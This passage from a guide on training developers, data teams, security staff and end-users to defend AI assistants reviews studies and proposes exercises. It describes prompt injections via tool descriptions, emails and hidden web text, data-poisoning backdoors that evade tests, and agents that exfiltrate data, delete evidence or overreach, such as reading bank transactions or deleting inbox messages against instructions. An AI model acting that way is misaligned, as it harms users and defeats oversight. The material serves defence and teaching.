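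2. Verify hashes and signatures. A hash is a file's cryptographic fingerprint, and a signature shows who approved that version. The team should discard any download with the wrong hash, and stop a training run if the stored data fails its check. Neither check detects poison added before publication, or helps with newly crawled web pages, which have no approved version to compare them with. The guidance suggests trusting web material only if it appears on many sites, but an attacker who automates comments could put the same claim on many sites.

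3. Restrict who can write. Only a few named people and programs should be able to change training data, stored ratings or the documents an assistant searches. This does not stop somebody who has permission or has stolen it. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, cites IBM research showing that an attacker with valid login details could poison training data on widely used commercial platforms. Restrictions also fail if an approved program copies in text from strangers, as the lighting shop's did.

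4. Inspect new batches. Before each training run, remove duplicates, search for unusual examples and read a random sample. Reading a sample is unlikely to reveal a small attack. If 10 million documents include 250 poisoned ones and the team reads 1,000, it has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. Automatic filters can read everything but may not recognise the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four kinds of filter on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones, and most configurations found none. In Draganov and colleagues' study, even a filter that knew exactly how the attack worked caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Inspection is still worthwhile because it stops cruder attacks. One of the same filters caught every example of an older attack that inserted an odd word.

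5. Test before and after retraining. Give the old and new models the same tasks and compare their tool calls as well as their answers. Include subjects on which somebody would profit from a changed answer. The guidance says that sudden, dramatic changes suggest an attack, but a backdoor may cause none on ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, while the clean one scored 58.3%. Direct questions about a model's preferences can expose simpler attacks. In Draganov and colleagues' tests they raised suspicion about a poisoned model every time, but also about a clean model 30% of the time, and they worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

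6. Keep a clean version to return to. Store dated copies of the data, the model and the document store, and practise restoring them. A copy is clean only as far as anyone knows, and may contain poison that the team hasn't yet discovered. The team should therefore keep copies from several dates and use the provenance log to choose between them.

The guidance's advice to add clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples needs a warning. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this would do little against a backdoor.

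An attack could pass all six steps if a supplier poisoned a dataset before signing it, wrote the examples in ordinary language and chose a trigger that no tester would guess. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what an agent does, for example by checking risky commands before they run. The data team can tell developers which models and datasets it can't vouch for, so that they can set permissions accordingly.

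### Teaching people to find poison as well as plant it

After surveying professionals, Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag exercises and tried them with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers had advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and all but one of the students had done such exercises before. Each student received $50 for an hour, which included 15 minutes for each exercise and questions about their attitudes before and after.

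In the first exercise, students trained a program called LollyAI to sort sentences into six product categories. It started with no data and retrained whenever a student typed a sentence. Twelve students obtained the hidden token by raising the program's confidence above 80% on all six test sentences. The exercise showed how a user's input can change a model, but it didn't involve an attack.

The second exercise was a poisoning attack on a bakery's ordering chatbot that learned from users' messages. The chatbot was a simple text classifier, not a large language model. Students had to send misleading messages until it mistook the shop's best-selling cookie for another product. Nobody succeeded, although eight of the 15 said that 15 minutes was enough time.

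Students were as interested in machine learning afterwards as before. More of them thought that capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn subjects such as machine learning, and more disagreed that machine learning and security were unrelated. Agreement that the exercises were good for learning security fell slightly. These small changes are weak evidence because the study had only 15 volunteers and no control group. The students had also just done two exercises connecting machine learning with security, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

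The paper reports a correlation between students' fields of study and their preference for this kind of exercise, with a p-value of 0.006. The calculation repeats the statistical mistake in the survey of professionals. The correct p-value, based on the published answers, is about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The study shows that enthusiasts will engage with this material, but it didn't test whether they could protect a dataset afterwards. Kakkad and colleagues plan to add hints, realistic cases and more levels of difficulty, with defences taught at the advanced level. Data teams should learn defences earlier, because removing poisoned data is the part they will have to do at work.

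A better exercise would take about two hours and use a small program that sorts the lighting shop's emails into the four request types from its redesigned assistant. The trainer provides 2,000 labelled emails, a log showing who added each one, and several dated copies of the dataset. Working in pairs, learners add no more than 40 emails to make the program treat any damaged-lamp complaint that mentions a bayonet fitting as a delivery question. The program must still sort other emails correctly. Pairs who are stuck after 15 minutes receive a worked example so that everyone reaches the second half.

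The pairs then exchange datasets without revealing their triggers. Each pair receives one complaint, from a customer who reported a cracked lamp and got a reply about delivery times. They have to work out which emails the program sorts incorrectly, find the training examples that cause the errors and use the log to look for others from the same source. They then remove the poisoned examples, retrain the program and show that it correctly sorts the complaint and a set of ordinary emails.

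The trainer adds two complications. The most recent backup already contains some of the poison, so restoring it doesn't solve the problem. One pair receives an unpoisoned dataset, in which a labelling mistake caused the complaint. Learners who assume that every error is an attack will waste time looking for a culprit and may delete good data.

Trainers should score each pair on how many poisoned emails they removed, how many good emails they lost and whether the trigger still works. A pair that deletes 500 emails to remove 40 poisoned ones can do more harm to the dataset than the attack did. Nobody has tested this exercise, so trainers should also have learners clean an unfamiliar dataset a few weeks later and compare their results with those of colleagues who haven't yet taken the course.

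## Training security staff to test AI systems and handle incidents

Some attacks will get past careful developers and data teams. Security staff need to find weaknesses before release if they can, and otherwise detect attacks and repair the damage. Experienced analysts already have many of the necessary skills. In its advice on AI incidents, Microsoft says it still makes sense to contain the damage first, communicate openly and learn from each case.

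Some of security staff's other habits will mislead them when they work with AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that conventional incident response assumes predictable behaviour, patchable flaws, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. A language model can ignore malicious instructions in an email once and follow them the next time, so a single passed test is weak evidence that the system is secure. The hostile input may also be ordinary prose. In an example from Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, hidden text skews an analyst's summary of a link without any malicious code.

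Analysts also have to learn that a fix may mean removing a permission, deleting documents or retraining a model instead of installing a software patch.

### Testing: report a rate, not a pass

Testers should write down the scope before attacking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't meaningfully compare attack success rates without knowing what counted as success, what the attackers were trying to do and under what conditions. For the lighting shop's original assistant, success could mean proposing a refund of more than £50 for a lamp that the warehouse hasn't received. Testers would also record that the attacker can send emails but can't see the system prompt. They then check each proposed refund against the warehouse records, which is more reliable than asking another language model to judge.

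The scope must also give the number of attempts allowed. Some studies count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works, while others allow only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such results to comparing patients' two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five harmful tasks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

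Testers also need to write attacks for the specific product they are testing. CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and then tested them on others. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81%. The model they tested is now old, but the method is still sound.

Every attack success rate needs a margin of uncertainty. A common choice is the Wilson 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the top of the range is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84). The true success rate could be as high as 79% after one failed attack, 16% after 20 and 1.3% after 300.

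Suppose a tester sends the shop's assistant 200 differently worded emails, and six produce an improper refund. The developer then rewrites the system prompt, and only one of 200 new emails produces an improper refund.

| Version | Successful attacks | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Rewritten prompt | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |

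The new prompt looks six times better, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of 0.3 percentage points to a fall of 5.9, so the test can't rule out that the new prompt made no difference. If the tester had sent 20 emails ten times each, the intervals would be too narrow, because repeats show how much the model's response to the same email varies but show little about how it responds to other emails.

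If the developer instead makes the refund tool check the warehouse records, the tester doesn't need hundreds of trials, because ordinary code gives the same answer every time.

A test report should give results for each kind of harm, since an average can hide a rare but very harmful attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a study of defences for agents, has a good format. It scores harm from 0 to 10 and reports separately how often an attack scored at least 8. It also counts completed ordinary tasks and wrongly blocked actions, which would reveal a defence that works by refusing everything. Its success rates are less useful, because the study simulated a model and assumed how likely it was to follow an attacker's instructions.

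### Detection: connect what the agent read to what it did

Investigators can reconstruct an incident only if the team kept records of it. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, includes a list of data to log. It covers most of the items below but has no specific field for human approvals, which a team should add.

| Keep | Why the investigator needs it |
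|---|---|
| The full prompt, including retrieved text | The model may have read something the user never saw, and the source may have changed since |
| The model's raw output | Running the same prompt again may give a different answer |
| Tool calls, with every value sent and returned | An approved tool can carry stolen data in an extra field |
| Approvals, with the exact screen shown | The approver may have been careless, or the screen may have left out the problem |
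| Versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions | A change in any of them can change the agent's behaviour |
| A session number that links all these records | Separate records may each look normal |

Microsoft's incident responders give an example of an attack that leaves only normal-looking records. A finance team's agent uses an outside company's tool to check suppliers' bank details. An attacker changes the tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how to use it, and adds a hidden instruction to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices, supposedly as a fraud check. When an employee asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent sends the summary to the attacker and gives the employee a plausible answer. The tool was approved, the employee was allowed to see the invoices, and there may be no alert.

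The clue is that the agent's actions don't match the request. A question about one supplier shouldn't require 30 invoices, and a bank check shouldn't include a summary of those invoices. Analysts should learn to read the whole session and identify what the user wanted, what outside content the agent read, and what it did next that the task didn't need. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, warns that checking only the final answer or the current tool call may miss the connection between these.

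Searching for suspicious phrases finds only some attacks. It may catch mass-produced ones with little effort, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. But it will miss a polite email claiming that a manager has waived a return. One of CoSAI's sample procedures scans for known attack templates and ends if it finds none, so analysts who followed it literally would close the lamp case at the first step.

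A guide that Microsoft (2026) announced in June gives investigators a better order of work. They start with who used the AI system and when, then look at what it accessed, and only then interpret the alerts. The guide relies first on metadata, such as names, times and files. At the lighting shop, metadata would show that the assistant read an email and proposed a refund. An honest customer's request would leave the same record, so the team would also need the text of the email.

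Keeping all this text creates a privacy risk, since prompts may contain customers' details or passwords. The team should limit who can read the logs and decide in advance how long to keep them.

### Response: stop the harm without destroying the evidence

Responders should first stop the agent from doing more damage, usually by disabling a tool and revoking its access keys. This rarely erases any data, but clearing the agent's memory or deleting a document does, so CoSAI advises responders to make copies before doing either. They need the prompt, the retrieved text, the memory, the document store and the tool descriptions as they were during the attack.

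Next, they look for other affected sessions. At the lighting shop, an analyst would search for every session in which the assistant read the hostile email, then for anything it saved afterwards. That search would lead to the false help article, and then to each customer who received its advice. Searching only for the sender's address would miss those customers.

Responders then decide what to restore or roll back, which depends on where the hostile text ended up.

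| What the attacker changed | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| One email or web page | Block the source and limit the tool that the agent misused |
| The document store or agent's memory | Remove the text and everything derived from it, then rebuild the search index |
| A tool's description | Disconnect the tool, or return to a reviewed version |
| Data that a model has since learned from | Return to an earlier model and retrain without that data |

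Responders can tell these cases apart by repeating the task many times in a clean session, without the suspicious document or the agent's memory. If the bad behaviour stops, the cause was probably something the model read, though a backdoor is still possible. If the behaviour continues, they should suspect the system prompt, the tools or the model itself.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds two easily forgotten jobs to incident response: telling affected users and including the attack in the organisation's future tests. A lawyer should advise on reporting deadlines, which vary by country and industry.

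### The security team's own AI tools

Many security teams now use language models and worry about what the models will miss. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviewees were analysts, engineers, managers and testers at 17 organisations, and the interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026.

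Participants liked using models to write reports and summarise news about threats, but most didn't want a model making important decisions about incidents. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks the researchers asked about. They feared that a tired or hurried analyst would accept a model's wrong answer and let an attacker stay in the network. False alarms have long been the main complaint in this work, but one security chief said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

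Most participants wanted models to raise an alarm when in doubt. This could bring back the old problem of false alarms. One manager's model, for example, kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Several participants also wanted experienced staff to check the models' output, but junior staff get the most help from these tools and are the least able to spot the tools' mistakes. Another common suggestion was to give models better information through retrieval, though only one participant reported doing so.

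The researchers left prompt injection off their list of risks, but participants kept raising it. One tester asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks".

The study records participants' opinions and does not measure how many attacks people missed. All the participants had used language models, and most were from Western Europe. The researchers also asked them to design an ideal workflow around a model, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Some of the participants' doubts about what models can do are probably already out of date. Their explanation of why people stop checking is likely to stay relevant for longer, because it depends on time pressure, fatigue and habit.

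An AI tool for security work needs at least as much care as a customer-service assistant, because it reads material from attackers. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests running them in isolated environments. A tool that summarises alerts shouldn't be able to close them, and one that reads suspicious emails shouldn't have access to staff records.

AI tools may also be weakest when no alert has fired. *SecRespond* (July 2026), a benchmark with 280 checkpoints, found that AI agents could identify problems that alerts pointed to, but struggled to search a compromised computer's disk on their own initiative and to finish the repairs. Newer models may do better, so a team should test the tool it uses. The team can add known attacks to the alert queue, then count how many the tool dismisses and how many of those mistakes the analysts catch.

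### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident as a trainer reveals it. This 90-minute exercise builds on Microsoft's invoice example. A security analyst leads the response, working with the agent's developer, a data engineer, a finance manager and a lawyer. They start with a diagram of the agent but aren't told that someone has changed a tool description.

| Minute | What the trainer reveals | Decision to look for |
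|---|---|---|
| 0 | A supplier says that a stranger knows the amount of its unpaid invoice. There have been no alerts. | Open an incident and ask which people and agents read that invoice |
| 15 | An employee asked about a different supplier. The agent read 30 invoices and sent a long extra field to the bank-checking tool. | Disable the tool and revoke its key, then copy the evidence before clearing anything |
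| 30 | Finance has to pay 40 suppliers today and wants the tool back. | Keep it off and have named staff check bank details another way |
| 40 | The security team's AI assistant has read the logs and says that the extra field is a required fraud check. | Open the original records and find out where this explanation came from |
| 55 | It came from the tool's description, which changed nine days ago. | Search every session that used the tool since then, and ask the lawyer whom to notify |
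| 70 | The company fine-tuned the agent's model last night on its conversations from the past week. | Withdraw the new model and keep the affected conversations out of future training |

The last 10 minutes are for scoring. Two observers should score the team separately before comparing notes.

| Decision | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the leak | Disabled the tool and revoked its key by minute 30 | Did only one, or did both late | Left the tool connected |
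| Keep the evidence | Copied logs, memory and the tool description before any reset | Copied only some of them | Reset the agent first |
| Keep paying suppliers | Agreed another way to check and who would do it | Stopped payments without a plan | Reconnected the tool |
| Question the AI assistant | Checked its claim against the original records | Doubted it but didn't check | Accepted it |
| Find everyone affected | Searched all sessions since the change | Searched only one employee's sessions | Looked at one session |
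| Choose what to roll back | Withdrew the model and held back the data | Did only one | Did neither |

The individual scores are more useful than the total, because a team that scores 10 out of 12 may still have reconnected a tool that was leaking invoices. For each low score, the group should agree on a change, who will make it and by when. If people argued about who could switch off the agent, a manager should decide who can. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises.

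CoSAI recommends holding exercises like this every quarter with different scenarios. It also recommends technical drills, which matter because people can say "search every session" without knowing how to do it. In a drill, analysts find the sessions in the real logging system while the trainer records how long the search takes.

### Choosing a course

Employers can buy short introductions, access to practice platforms, or longer courses that end in a practical exam. The trade article *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a course that the security company SpecterOps made with OpenAI and launched in October 2026. Alternatives include Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI*, SANS's beginner course *SEC411* and advanced course *SEC545*, OffSec's *AI-300*, and Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Masterclass*. Most of the details below are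 sellers' claims.

| Course | Content | Assessment or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps and OpenAI, as described by Lagonsin | 8 hours with labs on building, attacking and using AI systems | No exam mentioned |
| Antisyphon Training | 8 hours on attack and defence | Certificate of completion |
| SANS, SEC411 | At least 14 hours and three labs; no AI experience needed | No exam mentioned |
| SANS, SEC545 | 20 labs on defending AI applications, for experienced security staff | Linked to the GIAC AI Platform Security certificate |
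| OffSec, AI-300 | 50 to 100 hours on attacking AI systems, from $1,749 | 24-hour practical exam |
| Learn Prompting | Talks and projects on the HackAPrompt practice platform | 24-hour practical assessment |

The SpecterOps course would suit a security team that is new to language models. It covers how the models work, how attackers manipulate them, and how to use OpenAI's models for tasks such as testing and reverse engineering. Because that last topic is about using AI rather than protecting it, the eight hours include less on defending AI products than the title might suggest. Lagonsin doesn't list AI incident response among the topics and reports no results on what participants could do afterwards.

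OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the course, which comes with 30 days of access to OpenAI's coding agent. In June, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined an OpenAI partner programme that gives it access to advanced models. These ties give buyers reason to be wary of either company's praise for the course, though they don't make the teaching wrong.

Practice platforms let people try many attacks safely, but like capture-the-flag exercises, they may teach little about defence. Buyers should also check that a platform is designed to train people. SpecterOps sells practice networks for training security teams, but its similarly named "Cyber Ranges for AI" test what AI models can do.

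A practical exam is better evidence of skill than a certificate of completion. OffSec says its course teaches people to attack systems that don't always respond the same way, and that its exam is a supervised attack on a realistic company. Passing would suggest that someone can break into an AI system, but it wouldn't show that they can estimate how often an attack works or trace an incident through nine days of logs.

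Sellers promote these courses by their content, labs and exams and don't cite trials comparing trained and untrained staff, so an employer should choose a course to fit the trainee's job. The long OffSec course could be justified for someone whose job is to attack products, while an incident responder would probably gain more from SEC545's focus on defence. A small team could take a short course and spend the money it saves on practising with its own logs. Before paying for more places, the team could give the first few people trained an unfamiliar agent log from a staged attack and see whether they find the document that started the attack.

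## Training end-users to supervise AI assistants

Developers can restrict an assistant before release and security staff can investigate it after an incident, but the user is often the only person watching while it works. Many products therefore rely on users to notice problems and refuse harmful actions. In studies, people have mostly done this poorly. A course for end-users should spend less time on recognising attacks and more on deciding what an assistant can access.

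### How often people notice a compromised assistant

*Are You Sure?* reports the largest test, which used HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace built for the study. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users with university degrees, and gave each person three of nine tasks to complete with an AI agent. They had prepared an attack for each of the nine tasks.

For example, hidden text in a job advertisement made an agent spell "University" as "Universität" in a cover letter. An email agent followed instructions in a hostile message to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence. A travel assistant compared two ride services using a tool whose description had been altered to include an instruction to add $10 to one company's fare. In the other scenarios, agents exaggerated a job applicant's qualifications, miscalculated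 a depression score, misjudged a piece of code, recommended a malicious software package, invented citations, and put a user's health details in a flight booking.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. After every task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | What participants saw | Noticed something unusual |
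|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Interactive alert | A box that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even fewer could correctly identify what was wrong, though the share rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the interactive alert. The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

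Participants' confidence did not predict whether they noticed attacks. About three-quarters said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems in AI output. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident noticed 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they seldom did.

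The exact percentages are less reliable than they look because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. According to its methods section, the researchers randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If people moved between groups after the random assignment, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

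The paper also describes the percentages as shares of participants, which doesn't fit its other figures. It reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, but gives an overall noticing rate of 14.1%. The percentages make more sense as shares of tasks, since each person did three. With either set of group sizes, the gap between the disclaimer and the interactive alert is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the reminder and the interactive alert plausibly could be.

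Every participant received some warning, so the study can't show whether the disclaimer helped. Only 24% of those who received it said they had noticed it. The interactive alert probably had an advantage it would lack in real use, because the researchers knew where the attacks were. A real product would have to detect an attack before it could interrupt the user, and if it could detect attacks reliably, it could often block the action instead.

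The researchers also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. The differences are only about three to four percentage points, one of the professional groups had just 21 people, and the paper gives no significance test for them. People with postgraduate degrees did worse than people with less education, at 4.6% against 10.7%, but a postgraduate degree doesn't necessarily include security training. The results give no reason to excuse technical staff from a course, but they don't show that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks.

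The study's most important claim for training is that people learn from experiencing a simulated attack. The researchers call HAT-Lab a "security flight simulator" and report that, in the groups with the two stronger warnings, over 90% of people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. This is weak evidence of learning. The figure excludes everyone who missed the attacks, some of whom came away trusting AI more. The researchers didn't check whether people who said they would be more cautious later behaved differently, and they had no comparison group that skipped the simulation.

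The researchers may also have missed a chance to measure learning directly. Their sample questionnaire explains the attack after the task, so participants could have been more wary during the next one. Comparing each person's first and third tasks would reveal more than asking them about future caution.

Some of the attacks were almost impossible for users to see. A user looking at two fares has to open the other company's app to find out that one is $10 too high. An assistant that has sent personal details to a stranger can still show its user an ordinary summary of the inbox, as Dziemian and colleagues also found in their competition. A low score in these scenarios reflects what the product displays as much as how carefully the user looks.

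### What people approve when the assistant asks

Many products ask the user before acting, which should be easier to handle than an attack hidden in finished work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. These included reading recent bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

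One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had decided in advance which actions could run automatically, and the rest, including all seven overreach actions, went to the user. The third group set its own policy before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission design | People | Requests per person | Overreach requests approved | Overreach actions blocked |
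|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Automatic routing | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| Policy written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the resulting overreach requests. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped both attempts to read it without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

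The approval rates are not directly comparable, because people in the policy group saw only the requests that their own rules sent them. Yan also added people to that group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar in the original random sample, although only 16 people in it had policies. The difference between policies and automatic routing was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that user-written policies did worse than approving each action.

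Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Letting it read bank transactions to help with a travel budget is harder to defend, but 35% of people in the first group approved it. No real money or data was at stake, and the assistant overreached without an attacker's involvement. An attacker could write a more persuasive request.

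Participants felt equally in control with all three designs, so a company that surveyed its staff about an approval system would learn little about how well the system protected them.

An 18-action day is also too short to show what happens after months of use. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, especially when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80, people switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive person could not have made an informed choice.

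### Why checking often fails

People who check an assistant's work often check the wrong thing. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results. For 79% of the defects they missed, participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

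In 65 of the 71 cases, participants had done some checking beyond the compulsory test. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One program left out refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had worked. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. This is encouraging for exercises that show people their own mistakes, but the study had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

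Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. The participants were also programmers looking for accidental errors, and office workers facing a deliberate attack might do worse.

A better display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test by the same team, one participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a food order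 and believed it, although the shopping basket contained only two. Users should learn to check the result itself, in this case the basket, rather than rely on the agent's log.

Supervision can help even when people don't understand what has gone wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share data. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. They could pause a recording or abandon the task, and letting the recording play counted as approval.

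On 10 of the 16 designs, supervised agents avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text says supervision improved avoidance on 14.) With pre-ticked boxes, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But only about 11 people encountered each design in each condition, and some of the improvement was due to the agent, Operator, which was the most cautious one the researchers had tried.

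Much of the improvement came from people abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Abandoning a task had no consequences for them in the study, but at work they would have had to do it themselves. They were also slightly less likely to notice that a website was manipulative when they were supervising. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

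### What a three-minute lesson changed

Direct trials of user training are much rarer than studies of users' mistakes. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) is one of the few with a control group. It randomly assigned 151 people to one of two three-minute lessons. The main lesson told people to think for themselves before relying on AI and to confirm important information through another source. The control lesson covered software updates, passwords, phishing, backups and network security. Everyone then took the same 18-question test.

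The people who had learned to think and verify scored 65.3% on average, against 57.4% for the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is a respectable gain for three minutes of training. Of the five subjects tested, only integrity, which meant checking claims against sources, and ethics showed significant gains. The ethics result (p = 0.046) would not remain significant after the usual correction for testing five subjects separately. On the awareness questions, the trained group scored 62.0% and the control group 57.8%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.17).

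None of the published questions involved supervising an agent. To test awareness, Aydin asked people to judge statements such as a report of a new bamboo battery. Other questions showed suspicious emails, including one in which a chief executive asked for gift cards. For that email, 80% of the trained group chose to check with the executive through another channel, compared with 65% of the control group. People took the test straight after the lesson and said what they would do, so the results don't show what they did later.

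The trial supports teaching people to use a second source, a specific action they can practise. It doesn't support Aydin's recommendation that AI companies replace their general warnings with the phrase "Think First, Verify Always", because it tested a lesson with examples, not the phrase alone. A phrase that appears on every screen may also soon become as easy to ignore as the HAT-Lab disclaimer.

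Another approach is to teach people at the moment they meet a risk. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a browser extension that does this for general cybersecurity. Volunteers used it for about two weeks and gave it good ratings, but the researchers measured only the volunteers' opinions and ran no controlled comparison. The trials of phishing training provide more evidence on this kind of teaching.

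### Why "be careful" fails

Advice to be careful with AI is too vague to act on. In HAT-Lab, three-quarters of participants already said they often checked AI output, so most would probably have agreed with the advice and changed nothing. Some participants were concentrating on their assigned task, as a busy employee would.

The advice was also developed for a different kind of threat. People can treat an unexpected email from a stranger with suspicion, but they chose their assistant and asked it to do something. Being suspicious of every step would remove the reason to use it. Each correct result gives them another reason to check less, and for most results checking less is a sensible way to save time.

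Reading carefully also doesn't help users when the evidence is somewhere else. For example, reading a summary more slowly won't reveal white text on a white background in the original document. Users who become more suspicious in general may refuse more actions of every kind, including ones they need. Useful advice specifies a decision, when to make it and where to find the facts.

### A one-hour syllabus

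The course below has four parts, based on the mistakes people made in these studies. Nobody has tested the parts together. In the examples, a buyer at the lighting shop uses an assistant to help arrange a trip to a trade fair.

| Part | Time | What people practise | Sign that they have learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the assistant can reach | 20 minutes | Changing the settings of their own assistant | It has lost access that the task doesn't need |
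| Keep secrets and untrusted content apart | 10 minutes | Sorting files and messages into separate sessions | No session combines confidential data with a stranger's document |
| Check the few consequential actions | 20 minutes | Approving or refusing 12 requests | They stop the bad requests and let the good ones through |
| Stop and report | 10 minutes | Disconnecting an assistant in the middle of a task | They cut off its access and tell the right person |

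Limiting access comes first because it protects the user even if she later misses a problem. The buyer's assistant needs her calendar and a travel website but not the shop's customer records or her whole mailbox, so she disconnects those two. She then sets rules for what the assistant can still access. Yan's results suggest that people should set as many of these rules as they can in advance and save "ask" for decisions that depend on the details. The buyer might always allow searches for trains, never allow the assistant to read bank transactions, and have it ask before paying for anything.

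She should also give a narrow instruction, such as "find three hotels near the exhibition hall, but don't book one". This makes it easier to recognise an action she didn't request. An agent can still ignore such an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox.

The part of the training on keeping things separate addresses common risky behaviour. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Up to a third behaved in ways that could help an attacker, which might include uploading material from other people or connecting the chatbot to other programs. A few had shared passwords. The survey did not measure harm, but these habits matter more now that assistants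 can take actions.

An attack that steals information needs hostile text to reach the model, something worth stealing, and a way to send it out. Users can often keep these three from occurring together. The buyer can ask for a summary of an unknown supplier's brochure in a new session that has no access to her email, and keep the shop's price negotiations out of that session. She should never paste a password into a prompt. Trainers need to find out beforehand whether the product carries memories from one session to another, because if it does, a new session may not keep the brochure apart from private information. In one HAT-Lab scenario, the agent carried information about a user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking.

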